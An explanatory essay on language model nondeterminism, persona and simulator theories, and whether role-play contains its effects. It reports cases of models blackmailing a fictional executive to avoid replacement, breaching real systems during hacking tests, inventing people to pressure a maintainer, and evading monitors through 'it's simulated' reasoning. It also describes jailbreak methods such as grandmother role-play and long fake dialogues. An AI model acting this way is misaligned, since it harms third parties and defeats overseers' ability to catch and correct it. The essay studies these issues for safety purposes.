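The researchers also noticed that the output of OpenAI's embedding model changed at around the fourth or fifth decimal place when it used the cache. They suspected that the cache stored numbers at lower precision, but such differences can also occur without a cache.

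### The same prompt with different answers

Setting a language model's temperature to 0 should make its output repeatable, because the model then picks the most likely next token every time instead of drawing one at random. Yet the same prompt often still gets different replies. Thinking Machines' September 2025 article *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* starts its explanation with rounding.

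Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it adds from left to right, it gets 1,004, which it rounds to 1,000. Adding the second 4 again gives 1,004, so the total is rounded to 1,000. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, then 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. Real hardware keeps more digits, but the result of a long sum can still depend on the order of the additions.

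Thinking Machines found that unpredictable timing among a graphics card's many cores rarely causes the order to vary when a model is generating text, though many engineers had assumed it did. The programs involved combine results in a fixed order, so a server that processes exactly the same set of requests twice gives exactly the same replies.

A server handles many people's requests together in a batch, and users don't control the batch's size. In a large batch, each core can compute a whole sum by itself. In a small one, some cores would be idle, so the software may divide a sum between several cores and then add the parts. This changes the order of the additions, which can change how the result is rounded. The reply a user gets can therefore depend on how busy the service is.

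The article's experiment sent "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Alibaba model 1,000 times at temperature 0. The model produced 80 different replies, and the most common appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to the words "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in". Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". A tiny rounding difference can change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks. Each later token depends on the text before it, so the replies can then drift further apart.

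When the engineers forced the software to add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 replies were identical. The software also ran more slowly. In a separate test on a smaller model, a job that had taken 26 seconds took 42.

*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the number and version of graphics cards, as well as batch size, can alter a model's replies. The effect is strongest in reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before answering. A small early difference can lead to a different line of reasoning and sometimes a different final answer, which affects the model's test score.

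Every component here meets its specification. Floating-point rules specify how to round each addition, and the hardware follows them. The rules leave the order of the additions to the programmer, whose software uses whichever order is fastest.

### Do these effects change a safety conclusion?

Researchers on the MoSSAIC project, part of AI Safety Camp, use the word "substrate" for everything around a model's mathematical function that allows it to run, including the format of its weights and the memory chips. They argue from examples like GPUHammer that safety findings implicitly depend on the substrate, and that companies routinely change it without checking whether the findings still hold.

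GPUHammer illustrates the point well in one respect, since nobody could tell from a classifier's answers whether it was running on the A6000, which produced flips, or the 3080, which didn't. But the argument is about ordinary deployment, where some examples are much stronger than others. Their strength depends on whether someone who tested a model on one machine would be wrong about how it behaves for ordinary users on another.

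Bit flips would seldom mislead her. The published attacks need a hostile program running on the same card, and accidental flips are very unlikely to hit just the few bits that would remove a model's refusals and leave everything else working. Ten of the 16 bits in a weight belong to the fraction, where the GPUHammer flips had almost no effect. But to conclude that nobody can tamper with the model, she needs to know which card it runs on and whether error correction is on.

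Whisper Leak and cache timing don't change the model's replies, so they affect claims about privacy but not her findings about what the model writes. Before the repairs, a provider that promised confidential conversations could have been wrong even about ordinary ones, and testing the replies would not have revealed the leak.

MoSSAIC also includes an example that has little to do with hardware. Researchers often switch off a component of a model to find out what it does. Other components may partly compensate, which makes the one switched off look less important than it is. Rushing and Nanda (2024) estimated, using a measure they considered rough, that about 30 per cent of this compensation in one small model came from a step that only rescales the numbers passing through it. A researcher who forgot this step could draw a wrong conclusion about the model. But the step is part of the model's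 design and does the same thing on every machine, so moving the model to another card wouldn't affect whether her conclusion was true.

Rounding, by contrast, affects ordinary users all the time, but it has little effect on averages. If ten prompts in a test of 1,000 are so borderline that rounding decides whether the model refuses, the measured refusal rate can shift by at most one percentage point. Chat services also commonly choose tokens with some randomness, so a careful tester has to repeat each prompt anyway.

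Variation between replies to the same prompt matters more for a claim that a model never does something. "New York City" appeared in eight of 1,000 replies to a question about a birthplace. At that rate, someone who sent the prompt 100 times under the same conditions would have about a 45 per cent chance of never seeing that answer, while a service that received the prompt a million times would produce it roughly 8,000 times. A rare answer about a birthplace is harmless, but the rare reply could also be a dangerous answer to a request that the model normally refuses.

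*A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (2026) examines that possibility by running each prompt under two or more serving conditions, such as different batch sizes, and comparing the results prompt by prompt. The first results suggested that batching affected safety, but further checks supported only a limited claim about particular models. The concern is confined to prompts that are already close to the line between an answer and a refusal. So far there is little evidence that batching makes refusals unreliable in general. The paper also notes that earlier research on compression had already cast doubt on the assumption that making a model cheaper to run leaves its safety unchanged.

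Compression is MoSSAIC's best example. After training, companies often convert a model's weights from 16 bits to 8 or even 4 to save memory. This slightly alters a large share of the weights, permanently and for every user, without any attacker. According to MoSSAIC, scores on standard ability tests typically drop by less than 1 per cent at 8 bits and by 1 to 5 per cent at 4. Those tests don't measure refusals, so a model could score almost as well as before and still refuse less reliably. A company that has run its safety tests only on the 16-bit version needs to run them again on the compressed version that people will use.

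## What "it is only a fictional character" claims

When a company tests whether its language model will help with a burglary, the replies usually come from the polite adviser that answers by default. Suppose a novelist instead asks the model to play a burglar in his book. He writes the householder's lines and the model writes the burglar's. She lies to the householder, explains how she got through the back door, and says that people who keep jewellery in a drawer deserve to lose it. The usual answer to anyone this worries is that she is only a fictional character. To understand what that answer means, it helps to know how a program that predicts text came to portray a burglar.

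### From predicting text to portraying people

Developers first train a network on a vast collection of documents, adjusting its weights so that it gives a higher probability to the token that comes next. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, write the result as a conditional probability distribution, P(*w*ₙ₊₁ | *w*₁ … *w*ₙ), where *w*₁ to *w*ₙ are the tokens in the context. Each token drawn from this distribution is added to the context before the next one is drawn.

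Many of the documents are about people, and what people do next depends on what they want and know. If a woman in a story asks a colleague for a reference, and he secretly wants the same job, a good prediction of his letter has to account for his ambition. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) use the term "personas" for the characters a model learns to portray in this way. Personas can be real people, invented ones, or AI systems from news reports and films.

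The model doesn't have to settle on one burglar in advance. Suppose that after the first page a hardened professional and a nervous beginner fit the text equally well. If *c* stands for the kind of burglar, the probability of what comes next is

P(next | context) = Σ P(*c* | context) × P(next | *c*, context),

where the sum runs over the possible kinds. Say the beginner would run from a barking dog with probability 0.7 and the professional with probability 0.1. The chance that she runs is then 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.4. Now the novelist mentions her shaking hands, a detail four times as likely for a beginner. By Bayes' rule the probability that she is a beginner rises to 0.8, and the chance that she runs rises to 0.58.

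Shanahan and colleagues call such a spread of possible characters a superposition, and they illustrate it with the game of twenty questions. A chat model agrees to think of an object and answers yes or no until the player gives up and asks what it was. If the player then has the program generate that last reply again, it will sometimes name a different object that fits all the earlier answers equally well. A person who had really chosen an object could not do this. (A model that writes private notes before it replies could record its choice there.)

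*Simulators*, a 2022 essay by a writer known as janus, had described language models in similar terms, comparing a model to the laws of physics. The same laws govern a student who passes an exam and one who fails it, and nobody concludes from the failure that physics lacks the knowledge to pass. In janus's terms, the model is a simulator and the characters are simulacra, so the burglar's greed belongs to her rather than to the model, which would portray the detective just as readily.

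janus also argued against imagining a performer who enjoys playing roles. A performer who cared about predicting text well would have reasons to steer conversations towards predictable text and to resist being switched off. But in this kind of training the model's predictions have no consequences that anyone scores, so training gives it no incentive to do either. The argument is a good one for models that have had only this training, which developers call base models. Chat models go through a further stage in which developers do score the text they generate.

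### How the Assistant became the default

A base model can serve as a simple chatbot. Developers give it the opening of a transcript in which someone talks to a helpful assistant, and the model continues the assistant's lines. One early version used fourteen sample conversations. The weakness of this method is that the user's messages become part of the character's description, so the user can change the character, deliberately or not. Shanahan and colleagues use this to explain why Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some users and declared its love to others in February 2023, although Microsoft had also trained the model further.

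In the further stage, called post-training, developers adjust the weights using dialogues between a user and an assistant, reinforcing helpful and accurate replies and discouraging harmful ones. According to Marks and colleagues, this mostly refines one of the personas the model could already portray. They call that character the Assistant and use "AI assistant" for the whole system of network and software. The novelist is using an AI assistant and made his request to the Assistant, but the lines he now reads are the burglar's.

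nostalgebraist (2025), in *the void*, argues that the developers left this character badly underwritten. They asked for someone helpful, honest and harmless, and the model had to fill in the rest, partly from what people write about language models. Marks and colleagues give an example of such filling in. They began a Claude model's private reasoning for it, with words about not revealing its secret goal, and the model continued with "making paperclips", the stock ambition of runaway machines in writing about AI. Their opening words assumed that there was a secret goal, so the reply is poor evidence that the model had one. But it does suggest that the missing detail came from stories.

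### Which levels engineers built

Engineers designed every layer of an ordinary computer for other people to build on. A language model can also be described at several levels, but nobody designed the top level for that purpose.

At the lowest level, the word "crowbar" results from a long series of multiplications and additions. Engineers specified each operation, although training set the weights. One level up is the distribution over next tokens, in which "crowbar" might have a probability of 0.3. Engineers also designed the network's last step, which turns its scores into positive numbers that add up to 1, and the program that picks the token relies on that. This guarantee covers only the form of the numbers, so working instructions for opening a lock can still get a high probability. Post-training can make them unlikely, and tests can measure how often they still appear.

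At the top level, a woman wants to open a door. No component of the program corresponds to her, and Shanahan and colleagues offer talk of characters as a way to describe behaviour, without claiming that the network represents characters internally. Later experiments suggest that networks do represent characters, at least in part. Marks and colleagues cite Lu and others (2025), who found a direction in a network's internal activity that tracks how much the speaker resembles the Assistant. Pushing the activity away from the Assistant made models stop presenting themselves as AI assistants. The direction also existed in the base models, where it seemed to represent helpful, professional humans.

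So a character can be more than a figure of speech. But researchers had to discover these patterns by experiment, whereas operating system programmers can read the processor's manual before they start. The nearest thing to a manual for the Assistant is a document such as Claude's constitution, in which Anthropic describes the character it wants. Training makes the model likely to behave as described, but it doesn't enforce the description the way a processor enforces a page table.

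Sometimes the top level stops applying. When Marks and colleagues sent Claude Opus 4.5 only the word "prompt" in curly brackets, it replied with many lines of Python code. Programmers use that notation to mark where a user's message will go, so the model had apparently continued a program file in which no Assistant was speaking. Other researchers have found strings of near-gibberish that make models comply with harmful requests. No trait of the Assistant explains why these strings work. Marks and colleagues think they exploit faults in the network that disrupt its portrayal of the character, which they compare to getting a novelist drunk.

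### Operating system, router or shoggoth

Could the system still surprise someone who understood the Assistant completely? Marks and colleagues describe a range of views about where an AI assistant's goals might come from.

On the operating-system view, the network is a neutral engine. The burglar wants the jewels and the Assistant wants to help the novelist, but the network has no goals. In the strict form of this view, a chat model still only predicts text, with different expectations about the Assistant. A looser form allows small additions, such as a filter that keeps out sexual content.

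The opposite view is named after the shoggoth, a monster from H. P. Lovecraft's fiction that people in the field like to draw wearing a mask. On this view, the network is an agent with its own goals, possibly incomprehensible ones, and it plays the Assistant only because doing so serves them. It could distort the burglar's lines for its own ends, as an actor playing Hamlet might add a plea for higher wages. In a sufficiently unfamiliar situation, it might stop playing the Assistant.

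The router view lies in between. If a company rewards its model for keeping people in the conversation, post-training might produce a simple mechanism that makes the burglar more charming whenever the novelist's messages become short. She always behaves like a believable person and has no wish to keep him typing, but the system works towards that end. Marks and colleagues show that a router could also deceive. In their example, a model can portray Alice, whose knowledge runs to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Its developers train it to be knowledgeable but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to portray a lying Alice, or to switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. Bob tells the truth when he says he doesn't know, but the user is still misled.

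They expect a router's goal to be fairly easy to guess from the training that produced it. Their scheme also allows for other human-like agents behind the Assistant, such as an actor who plays it, or for a storyline that leads it to behave badly. The novelist's burglar might turn violent in chapter twelve because crime novels tend to escalate, even if nothing in her character suggested she would.

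A network's goals may not belong to its characters. Programs that started from random weights have learned superhuman chess and Go by reinforcement learning, so training can produce goal-directed behaviour without any characters to copy. Marks and colleagues reply that a language model already has a flexible way of portraying people who pursue goals, and that training probably adapts what is there before it builds something new, much as evolution turned one ancestral forelimb into wings and flippers. They accept that this may hold less well as companies do more post-training. Companies greatly expanded post-training in 2025, and their impression is that the persona model did not get any worse at predicting behaviour.

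The evidence so far rules out little except the extreme views. When Claude Opus 4.6 was asked for a poem about cats without the usual chat formatting, it continued the request as part of a data file, much as a base model would. This counts against a strong shoggoth with steady goals in every setting. But when researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the start of a list of instructions for making anthrax, also outside a chat, it always changed the subject, whereas a pure text predictor would have continued the list. In a coin-flip experiment, the model's preferences also affected text it was writing for the user. Defenders of the operating-system view can answer that the Assistant's traits have spread to everything the model writes.

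The authors say they are unsure which view is right. A weakness of their account is that it easily fits results after the fact. If playing burglars made a model less honest, a supporter could say that training had revealed the Assistant to be the sort of person who behaves like a burglar, and if it didn't, he could say that good actors remain themselves. Predictions made in advance would be more convincing. The authors also work at Anthropic, which works hard on Claude's character, and their account implies that this effort is well spent.

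### Four assurances in one sentence

Someone who calls the burglar "only a fictional character" may be making any of four claims:

1. What she says or does stays in the story.
2. Her values are not the Assistant's.
3. The role leaves nothing behind.
4. Nothing beneath her has goals of its own.

People often accept all four together, but one can fail while the others hold. For example, a perfectly neutral simulator could portray a burglar whose break-in instructions work on real doors.

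**What she says or does stays in the story.** This claim is about the model's output and where it goes. The story's boundary exists only when we describe the text as a story. At the level of tokens, an explanation of how to open a lock can be identical in a novel and a manual. The claim holds if the burglar says only that she worked at the lock until it gave, because the reader can't use that. It fails if he can follow her explanation and open a real door, especially if the Assistant would have refused to explain it to him directly. It can fail more directly when the model controls an email or bank account, because the program that carries out a payment does not check whether a character ordered it. Shanahan and colleagues remark that a user tricked into sending real money would find little consolation in learning that the system was only playing a role.

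**Her values are not the Assistant's.** This claim compares two characters, so both sides belong to the top level. "Values" here means the traits that predict how a character will act in new situations. The burglar's remark about jewellery doesn't refute the claim, since a perfectly honest writer would give a thief such lines. A better test is to ask for a burglar who never lies. If she still lies whenever it is useful, and a base model given the same request portrays an honest one, the lying probably comes from the Assistant.

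Jan Kulveit believes that traits cross over. In *A Three-Layer Model of LLM Psychology* (2024), which he wrote with help from a Claude model, he distinguishes a surface of stock responses, a stable character, and a "predictive ground" that can model anything in the training text. He reports that the character leaks into the roles it plays, so that Claude's Socrates is still recognisably Claude. By the same reasoning, Claude's burglar might be oddly considerate. That leak would be comforting, but it would still mean that Claude's values and the burglar's are not separate. Kulveit bases his theory on his long experience with these models, and he says that no tools yet exist to verify it. Comparing the two sets of values also assumes that the Assistant has stable values. In April 2026 nostalgebraist published what he called subjective observations that assistant personas seem increasingly incoherent.

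**The role leaves nothing behind.** A role could leave something in the context or in the weights. Taken literally, this claim is false within a conversation, because the burglar's lines stay in the context and every later token depends on them. Its defenders must mean that she makes no difference that matters. Like noninterference, this is a statement about two runs, so no single reply can refute it. A tester could have the model play a burglar in one set of conversations and a gardener in another, then ask the Assistant the same tax question in both. If it recommended hiding income in 20 of 1,000 replies after the burglar and in 2 of 1,000 after the gardener, the role would have left something behind.

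This is harder to dismiss for long books. Kulveit describes a known way to get past refusals by filling a prompt with a long invented dialogue in which the Assistant answers harmful questions. If the dialogue is long enough, the evidence in the context outweighs the character that post-training established. A burglar's dialogue is openly fiction and may have a much weaker effect, but a novel contains a lot of it.

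Ordinary use doesn't change a model's weights, but they do change if the company later trains the model on such scenes. Asking the retrained model unrelated questions in fresh conversations would then test whether the training had wider effects. Researchers have found that training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, can make it behave badly in other ways, a result called emergent misalignment.

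**Nothing beneath her has goals of its own.** This claim about the network is the one on which the operating-system and shoggoth views differ. Shanahan and colleagues made it firmly for base models. They wrote that the simulator has no goals, not even simulated ones, and that with a chatbot "it is role-play all the way down". They also warned that further training might blur the distinction between the simulator and its characters, and every widely used chat model has had such training.

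Strange behaviour by the burglar alone could not refute this claim, because she may just be a strange character. Stronger evidence would be a common direction across many unrelated roles. If burglars, detectives and householders in thousands of different novels all found reasons to keep the user talking, though none of them had a motive, a router would explain it. If the roles also worked towards something that no stage of training had rewarded, and kept doing so in settings unlike any in training, the shoggoth would become a serious explanation. Finding no such pattern would be weaker evidence against it, since an agent that understood the test could behave well until it was over. Kulveit raises this possibility, and says only that he hopes the ground layer of current models is not such an agent, "or at least not a fully awake" one.

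## When a character's words and actions have real effects

The novelist can read burglary scenes all afternoon without causing a burglary. Nearly all fiction is equally harmless, and this is the best argument for the first of the four claims, that what a character says or does stays in the story. A page of text does nothing by itself, so the burglar can cause harm outside the book only if somebody acts on her lines or is affected by them. An adult who knows he is reading a novel seldom does anything he wouldn't have done anyway. When she says that people who keep jewellery in a drawer deserve to lose it, he learns something about her but doesn't steal anyone's jewellery.

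This protection comes from the reader, though, and nothing in the model guarantees it. It is weaker if the reader wants to use the burglar's methods, or is a child who has come to depend on a character. If a program carries out the text directly, there is no reader to provide that protection.

### Instructions that work outside the book

The narrator of Nora Ephron's novel *Heartburn* (1983) is a cookery writer who gives recipes while she describes the end of her marriage. She is fictional, but readers can use her recipe to make a real vinaigrette. The philosopher John Searle argued in 1975 that novelists only pretend to make assertions, which is why nobody accuses them of lying when those assertions are false. A novelist doesn't have to vouch for what her narrator says, but a recipe works or fails whether or not anyone vouches for it.

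In Agatha Christie's *The Pale Horse* (1961), a murderer poisons people with thallium. Christie had worked in a hospital dispensary and described the symptoms accurately. In 1977 a nurse at a London hospital was reading the novel while doctors there struggled to diagnose a seriously ill child. She recognised the symptoms, and tests confirmed thallium poisoning.

Readers can seldom rely on a novel in this way, because a story's technical details only have to sound right. Someone who wants to copy a fictional crime can't tell which steps the author researched and which she made up. This uncertainty offers some protection, but less in a chat than in a book, because the user can ask the burglar to go over a step again, or leave the story and ask whether her method would work. The user can also test some things directly, such as by running a computer program that a character writes.

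People have deliberately used fiction to get dangerous instructions from chatbots. In 2023, users got around a chatbot's refusals by asking it to play their late grandmother, who supposedly used to recite such instructions as bedtime stories. The instructions could be correct even though the grandmother was invented.

The fictional request carries some information about the person making it, since most people who ask for a burglary scene probably want one. Suppose 999 out of 1,000 are writers and one is a burglar. A working method in the reply would help the burglar as much as a manual would, and whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm one person could do with it. A trick for opening a cheap padlock may be tolerable at those odds, but a method for making a biological weapon would not be. A tester can therefore delete the names and dialogue and judge any remaining instructions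 as if they had come from a manual. The writers lose little if the model leaves out the working details, since few scenes need them.

### Character.AI and the Garcia lawsuit

Character.AI is an app in which people chat with characters, many of them created by other users. The company displayed a reminder in its chats that everything the characters say is made up. This is sensible advice for someone consulting a character that poses as a doctor, but it is a little too sweeping, because the character can still state a correct dose.

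Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida who used the app, died by suicide in February 2024. That October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google. She alleged that he had become dependent on the characters, especially one based on Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*, and that characters had presented themselves to him as real people, including a therapist and a lover. She also alleged that the company's design of the app led to his death. No trial has tested these allegations.

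If they are true, the reminder dealt with the wrong danger. It warned users against believing what a character told them, but people can become attached to a character they know is invented, as readers of novels do. In a chat, unlike in a novel, Daenerys responds to what the user has just told her about his own day. His half of the conversation may not be fiction. When a user writes that he wants to die, the character's reply may be part of a story, but the person reading it may be in danger.

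In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, Anne Conway, allowed most of Garcia's claims to go ahead. At that stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true and decides only whether the law could give her a remedy, so Conway did not find that the app caused the boy's death. The company had argued that the First Amendment's protection of free speech barred the claims, but Conway was not prepared to hold, at that point, that the characters' output was speech. She also allowed Garcia to treat the app as a defective product where her complaint was about its design, such as a failure to check users' ages, rather than the ideas the characters expressed.

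In January 2026 the parties told the court they had agreed to settle. They did not publish the terms, and the case ended without a decision on what had caused the death or whether the output was protected speech. Character.AI had already barred users under 18 from open-ended chats in November 2025. The ban limits who can read the character's words, which an on-screen reminder could not do.

### A blackmailer called Alex

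A language model produces only text. To let it act, engineers connect it to a program that looks for requests in an agreed format, such as a tool's name followed by an address and a message, and carries them out. An email requested this way can reach someone only if the program is connected to a real mail server rather than an imitation, and the model's text can be identical in both cases.

*Agentic Misalignment* (2025) describes an Anthropic simulation in which 16 models from several developers each played Alex, an AI agent that handles a company's email. In the best-known version, Alex has instructions to serve American interests. The emails show that the company is turning away from that goal, that an executive, Kyle Johnson, is about to replace Alex with a system that has different priorities, and that Kyle is having an affair. The researchers also tried to remove Alex's honest options.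 Colleagues have already failed to change Kyle's mind, and nobody can reach the chief executive or the rest of the board in time.

Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each blackmailed Kyle in 96 of 100 runs, GPT-4.1 in 80 and GPT-4o in 15. When the researchers removed both the threat to Alex and the conflict over goals, none of the models blackmailed him. An instruction not to use anyone's personal affairs as leverage reduced Opus 4's rate from 96 to 37 per cent.

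Kyle is invented and the researchers had not connected Alex to a real mail server, so in this case the blackmail stayed in the story.

The obvious objection is that real offices seldom give an AI agent a motive, a secret and no alternative all at once. Fortune (2025) quotes the researchers' own caveat that they forced the models to choose between failure and harm, and that real deployments usually offer more options. They also knew of no such case in real use. To predict how often agents will blackmail people, someone would have to show that agents receive messages like these in ordinary work. The experiment better supports a narrower claim, that models which normally refuse harmful requests may write and send a threat when a role and a situation push them towards it.

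The models may have blackmailed Kyle because they could tell he was fictional. To examine this, the researchers asked Opus 4 to consider, before acting, whether it was in a test or a real deployment. In 500 runs, it wrote that it was in a test 324 times and that the situation was real 107 times, and it took no position in the other 69. It blackmailed Kyle in 6.5 per cent of the runs it had called a test and in 55.1 per cent of those it had called real.

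That counts against the idea that the model recognized the story as fiction and the blackmail was harmless play-acting. But the researchers didn't control whether the model called a run real. A model already absorbed in Alex's predicament may be more likely both to write that the situation is real and to blackmail someone, so the belief itself may have had little effect. The researchers also warn that a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it arrives at its actions.

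### The breaches disclosed in July 2026

The following year, Anthropic discovered that some of its models had been acting out a fictional scenario while connected to the real internet. Anthropic began looking for such cases in July, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), a review of 141,006 test runs found six in which a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to real systems, affecting three organisations in total.

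All six runs were capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model has to break into a fictional target's computers and find a hidden piece of information. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that ran the test environment.

In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name closely resembled its fictional target's, and obtained user data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model then used one victim company's credentials to get into its database. An internal research model broke into an unrelated organisation's systems after it lost contact with its own target. The earliest of these incidents dated from April. In a follow-up letter to Anthropic, the office of US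 Representative Casar objected that nothing suggested Anthropic would ever have found the incidents without OpenAI's disclosure.

Did the models think their targets were simulated? In July Anthropic said that they mostly had, at least at first, and it considered the incidents closer to operational failures than to failures of the models themselves. It changed its mind in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published that September, where it says it should not have made such strong claims on the basis of what Claude had written about its own beliefs. It also disclosed a fourth incident, from January. The answer is different for each model:

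| Model | How it described its targets | What reruns of parts of the incident showed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | A real company that was part of the exercise | Further signs that the company was real made no difference, but a notice forbidding access cut its activity there from about 69% of reruns to 23% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Simulated | More evidence that they were real changed what it wrote but had little effect on what it did |
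| Internal research model | Part of a replica of the internet, until it recognised a real company and stopped | It stopped in only 5.5% of reruns |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Machines belonging to the exercise, though it never called them simulated | Anthropic has not yet run this analysis |

Opus 4.7 correctly identified the company as real but was wrong about having permission. When researchers paused the run and asked whether it was authorised, it answered yes 75 per cent of the time. When they then asked who had authorised it, it always answered that nobody had.

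Mythos 5 is the hardest to interpret. Early in the run, it wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be an attack and unacceptable. It then persuaded itself that the internet was simulated, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026, which was correct. From then on, it interpreted whatever it came across as part of the simulation. When real security scanners installed its package, it took them for scripted actors in the exercise.

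Anthropic tested whether the model could have recognised that it was acting on real systems by showing other copies of Mythos 5 the results of its actions one at a time, without the preceding conversation. The copies judged that 79 per cent of the results came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly acknowledged signs that the systems were real in about 1 per cent of its actions.

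The researchers also reran the moment when Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan, adding evidence that the internet was real. Mythos 5 then acknowledged that it might be real in about 88 per cent of reruns, compared with 11 per cent before, but it went ahead in about 45 per cent either way. Only an outright statement that a machine was on the public internet and was not a replica kept it from publishing the package by its original route. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to publish the package in 22 per cent of reruns.

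Anthropic concludes that the model was biased towards carrying on when it interpreted the evidence, and was reckless about the harm it might do. Anthropic found no sign that the model had a goal beyond the exercise. The tests ran without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic includes in its released models, and the company considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told Claude to attack anything. An outside check matters because Anthropic was investigating its own product, and METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, has agreed to do one.

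These results seem to contradict those of 2025, when Opus 4 behaved worse in the runs it called real. When Anthropic rebuilt the Mythos 5 scenario as a genuine simulation, the model took a severely harmful action in 82 per cent of runs, and in all of those it had written that the environment, or the people in it, were fake. The instructions may explain the difference. Alex was an office assistant, so a test suggested that somebody was checking its conduct, whereas in a hacking exercise the fiction makes the attack permissible. If so, we cannot predict how a model will behave from whether it believes it is in a story unless we also know what it thinks the story allows.

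A separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, gives even less reason to rely on the model's beliefs. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer to accept it. The attempt failed. In the institute's follow-up tests, the model often continued even after being told that its target was a real person unconnected to the exercise. The invented people were also characters, but they could influence only a reader who didn't know they were fictional.

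The model's story can also mislead a program meant to monitor the model. Anthropic ran one of its monitoring systems, based on a Claude model, over the record of the Mythos 5 incident. The system flagged about 1 per cent of the actions because the written reasoning described everything as simulated. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about half.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) now advises organisations that test its models to tell a model "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". If a model is wrongly told that it has no access and believes it, it may take the real internet for part of the exercise. An instruction not to access the internet still applies if somebody has left a connection open, but the model has to keep following it. Mythos 5 stopped 90 per cent of the time when researchers reminded it to stay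 within its assigned targets immediately before a harmful step, and 40 per cent of the time when they gave the same reminder three turns earlier.

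## When playing a role changes the model

A reminder given three turns before a harmful step often had no effect on Mythos 5, so text in a conversation can lose its influence quickly. The novelist might hope that his burglar's lines fade in the same way, so that when he moves on from the book to his tax return, the Assistant no longer answers as a character who thinks careless people deserve to be robbed.

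A character the model plays could leave a trace in the rest of the conversation, in later conversations or in the model's weights, and the evidence is different for each.

### Later in the same conversation

As a network processes text, it produces long lists of numbers, called activations, and uses them to compute the next token. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) used them to measure how far a model has moved from its default character. They had three openly available models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, each answer 240 questions in each of 275 roles, from consultant to ghost. They averaged each model's activations for each role, and did the same for the model with no role to play.

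The Assistant Axis is the Assistant's average minus the average of the roles. If each list had only two numbers, and the averages were (6, 2) for the Assistant and (2, 2) for the roles, the axis would be (4, 0), and only the first number would matter. A reply's low position on this axis means its activations look more like those of a model playing somebody else.

The team then ran 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each of four subjects, with another model playing the user. When helping with coding and writing, the models stayed close to the Assistant. In therapy-like conversations and discussions of whether AI is conscious, all three ended up much further from it, although nobody had asked them to play a role. In a separate staged conversation, the user came to believe he was uncovering a new kind of mind and mentioned that his family was worried. Qwen told him he was "touching the edges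 of something real".

The content of the message just before a reply accounted for between 53 and 77 per cent of the variation in the reply's position, and Lu and colleagues conclude that the model's previous position mattered much less. Technical questions and practical requests kept the models near the Assistant, while requests to write in a particular voice drew them away. So a burglary scene would probably move the model away from the Assistant, and a question about tax would probably bring it back.

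One of their examples shows a partial return of this kind. They told Qwen to play an information broker who arranges insider trading, and it gave unethical information whenever they asked. They then asked it ordinary questions, such as how an amateur investor should do research, until its position was back in the Assistant's range. When they next asked about getting a fake passport, Qwen refused in half of the reruns. That is a large change from never refusing, but in the other half it was apparently still playing the broker.

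In a larger experiment, the team looked for harmful answers after a single turn. They asked Qwen ten harmless questions in each of the 275 roles, then followed each of these 2,750 openings with 440 different harmful requests. The further the first reply was from the Assistant, the more often the model complied with the harmful request. The correlation was between 0.39 and 0.52, so position explains roughly 15 to 27 per cent of the variation. The role itself also mattered, since demons gave more harmful answers than angels even though both were about equally far from the Assistant.

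This is weaker evidence of a lasting trace than it looks. The instruction to play the demon was still in the context when the harmful request arrived, and nobody had told the model to stop. The model may therefore have replied in character, rather than as an Assistant corrupted by the role. Distinguishing these explanations would require ending the role explicitly, then running the earlier test with the burglar and the gardener.

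Engineers can also hold a model near the Assistant by force. Lu and colleagues call their method activation capping. If *h* is the list of activations, *v* the axis scaled to length 1, and τ the lowest position they will accept, they replace *h* with

*h* − *v* × min(⟨*h*, *v*⟩ − τ, 0),

where ⟨*h*, *v*⟩ is the position of *h* on the axis. If the position is 2 and τ is 5, the formula adds 3 units of *v* and brings the position up to 5. If the position is already 5 or more, nothing changes. The team tested this on prompts that use a role to obtain harmful answers, which worked between 65 and 89 per cent of the time on the unprotected models. Capping cut the rate of harmful answers by nearly 60 per cent without lowering the models' overall scores on four standard tests. Qwen would still play the broker with the cap in place, but he now recommended legal alternatives or refused.

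The three models were well behind the leading ones even when the paper appeared, and none used long reasoning before answering. The long conversations also used simulated users. Larger commercial models may stay in the Assistant role more reliably, or drift in ways that a single axis doesn't capture.

### Why a new conversation starts clean

If nobody changes the weights and the service keeps no memory of earlier chats, the burglar cannot affect a new conversation at all. The probabilities for the next token depend only on the weights, *W*, and the context, *c*:

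P(next | *c*; *W*).

Generating text uses the weights but doesn't alter them, so an afternoon of writing burglary scenes leaves *W* unchanged. When the novelist opens a new conversation to ask about his tax return, its context doesn't contain those scenes either. The model therefore computes the same probabilities as if he had never invented the character. A human actor can't start afresh like this, because he remembers his performances.

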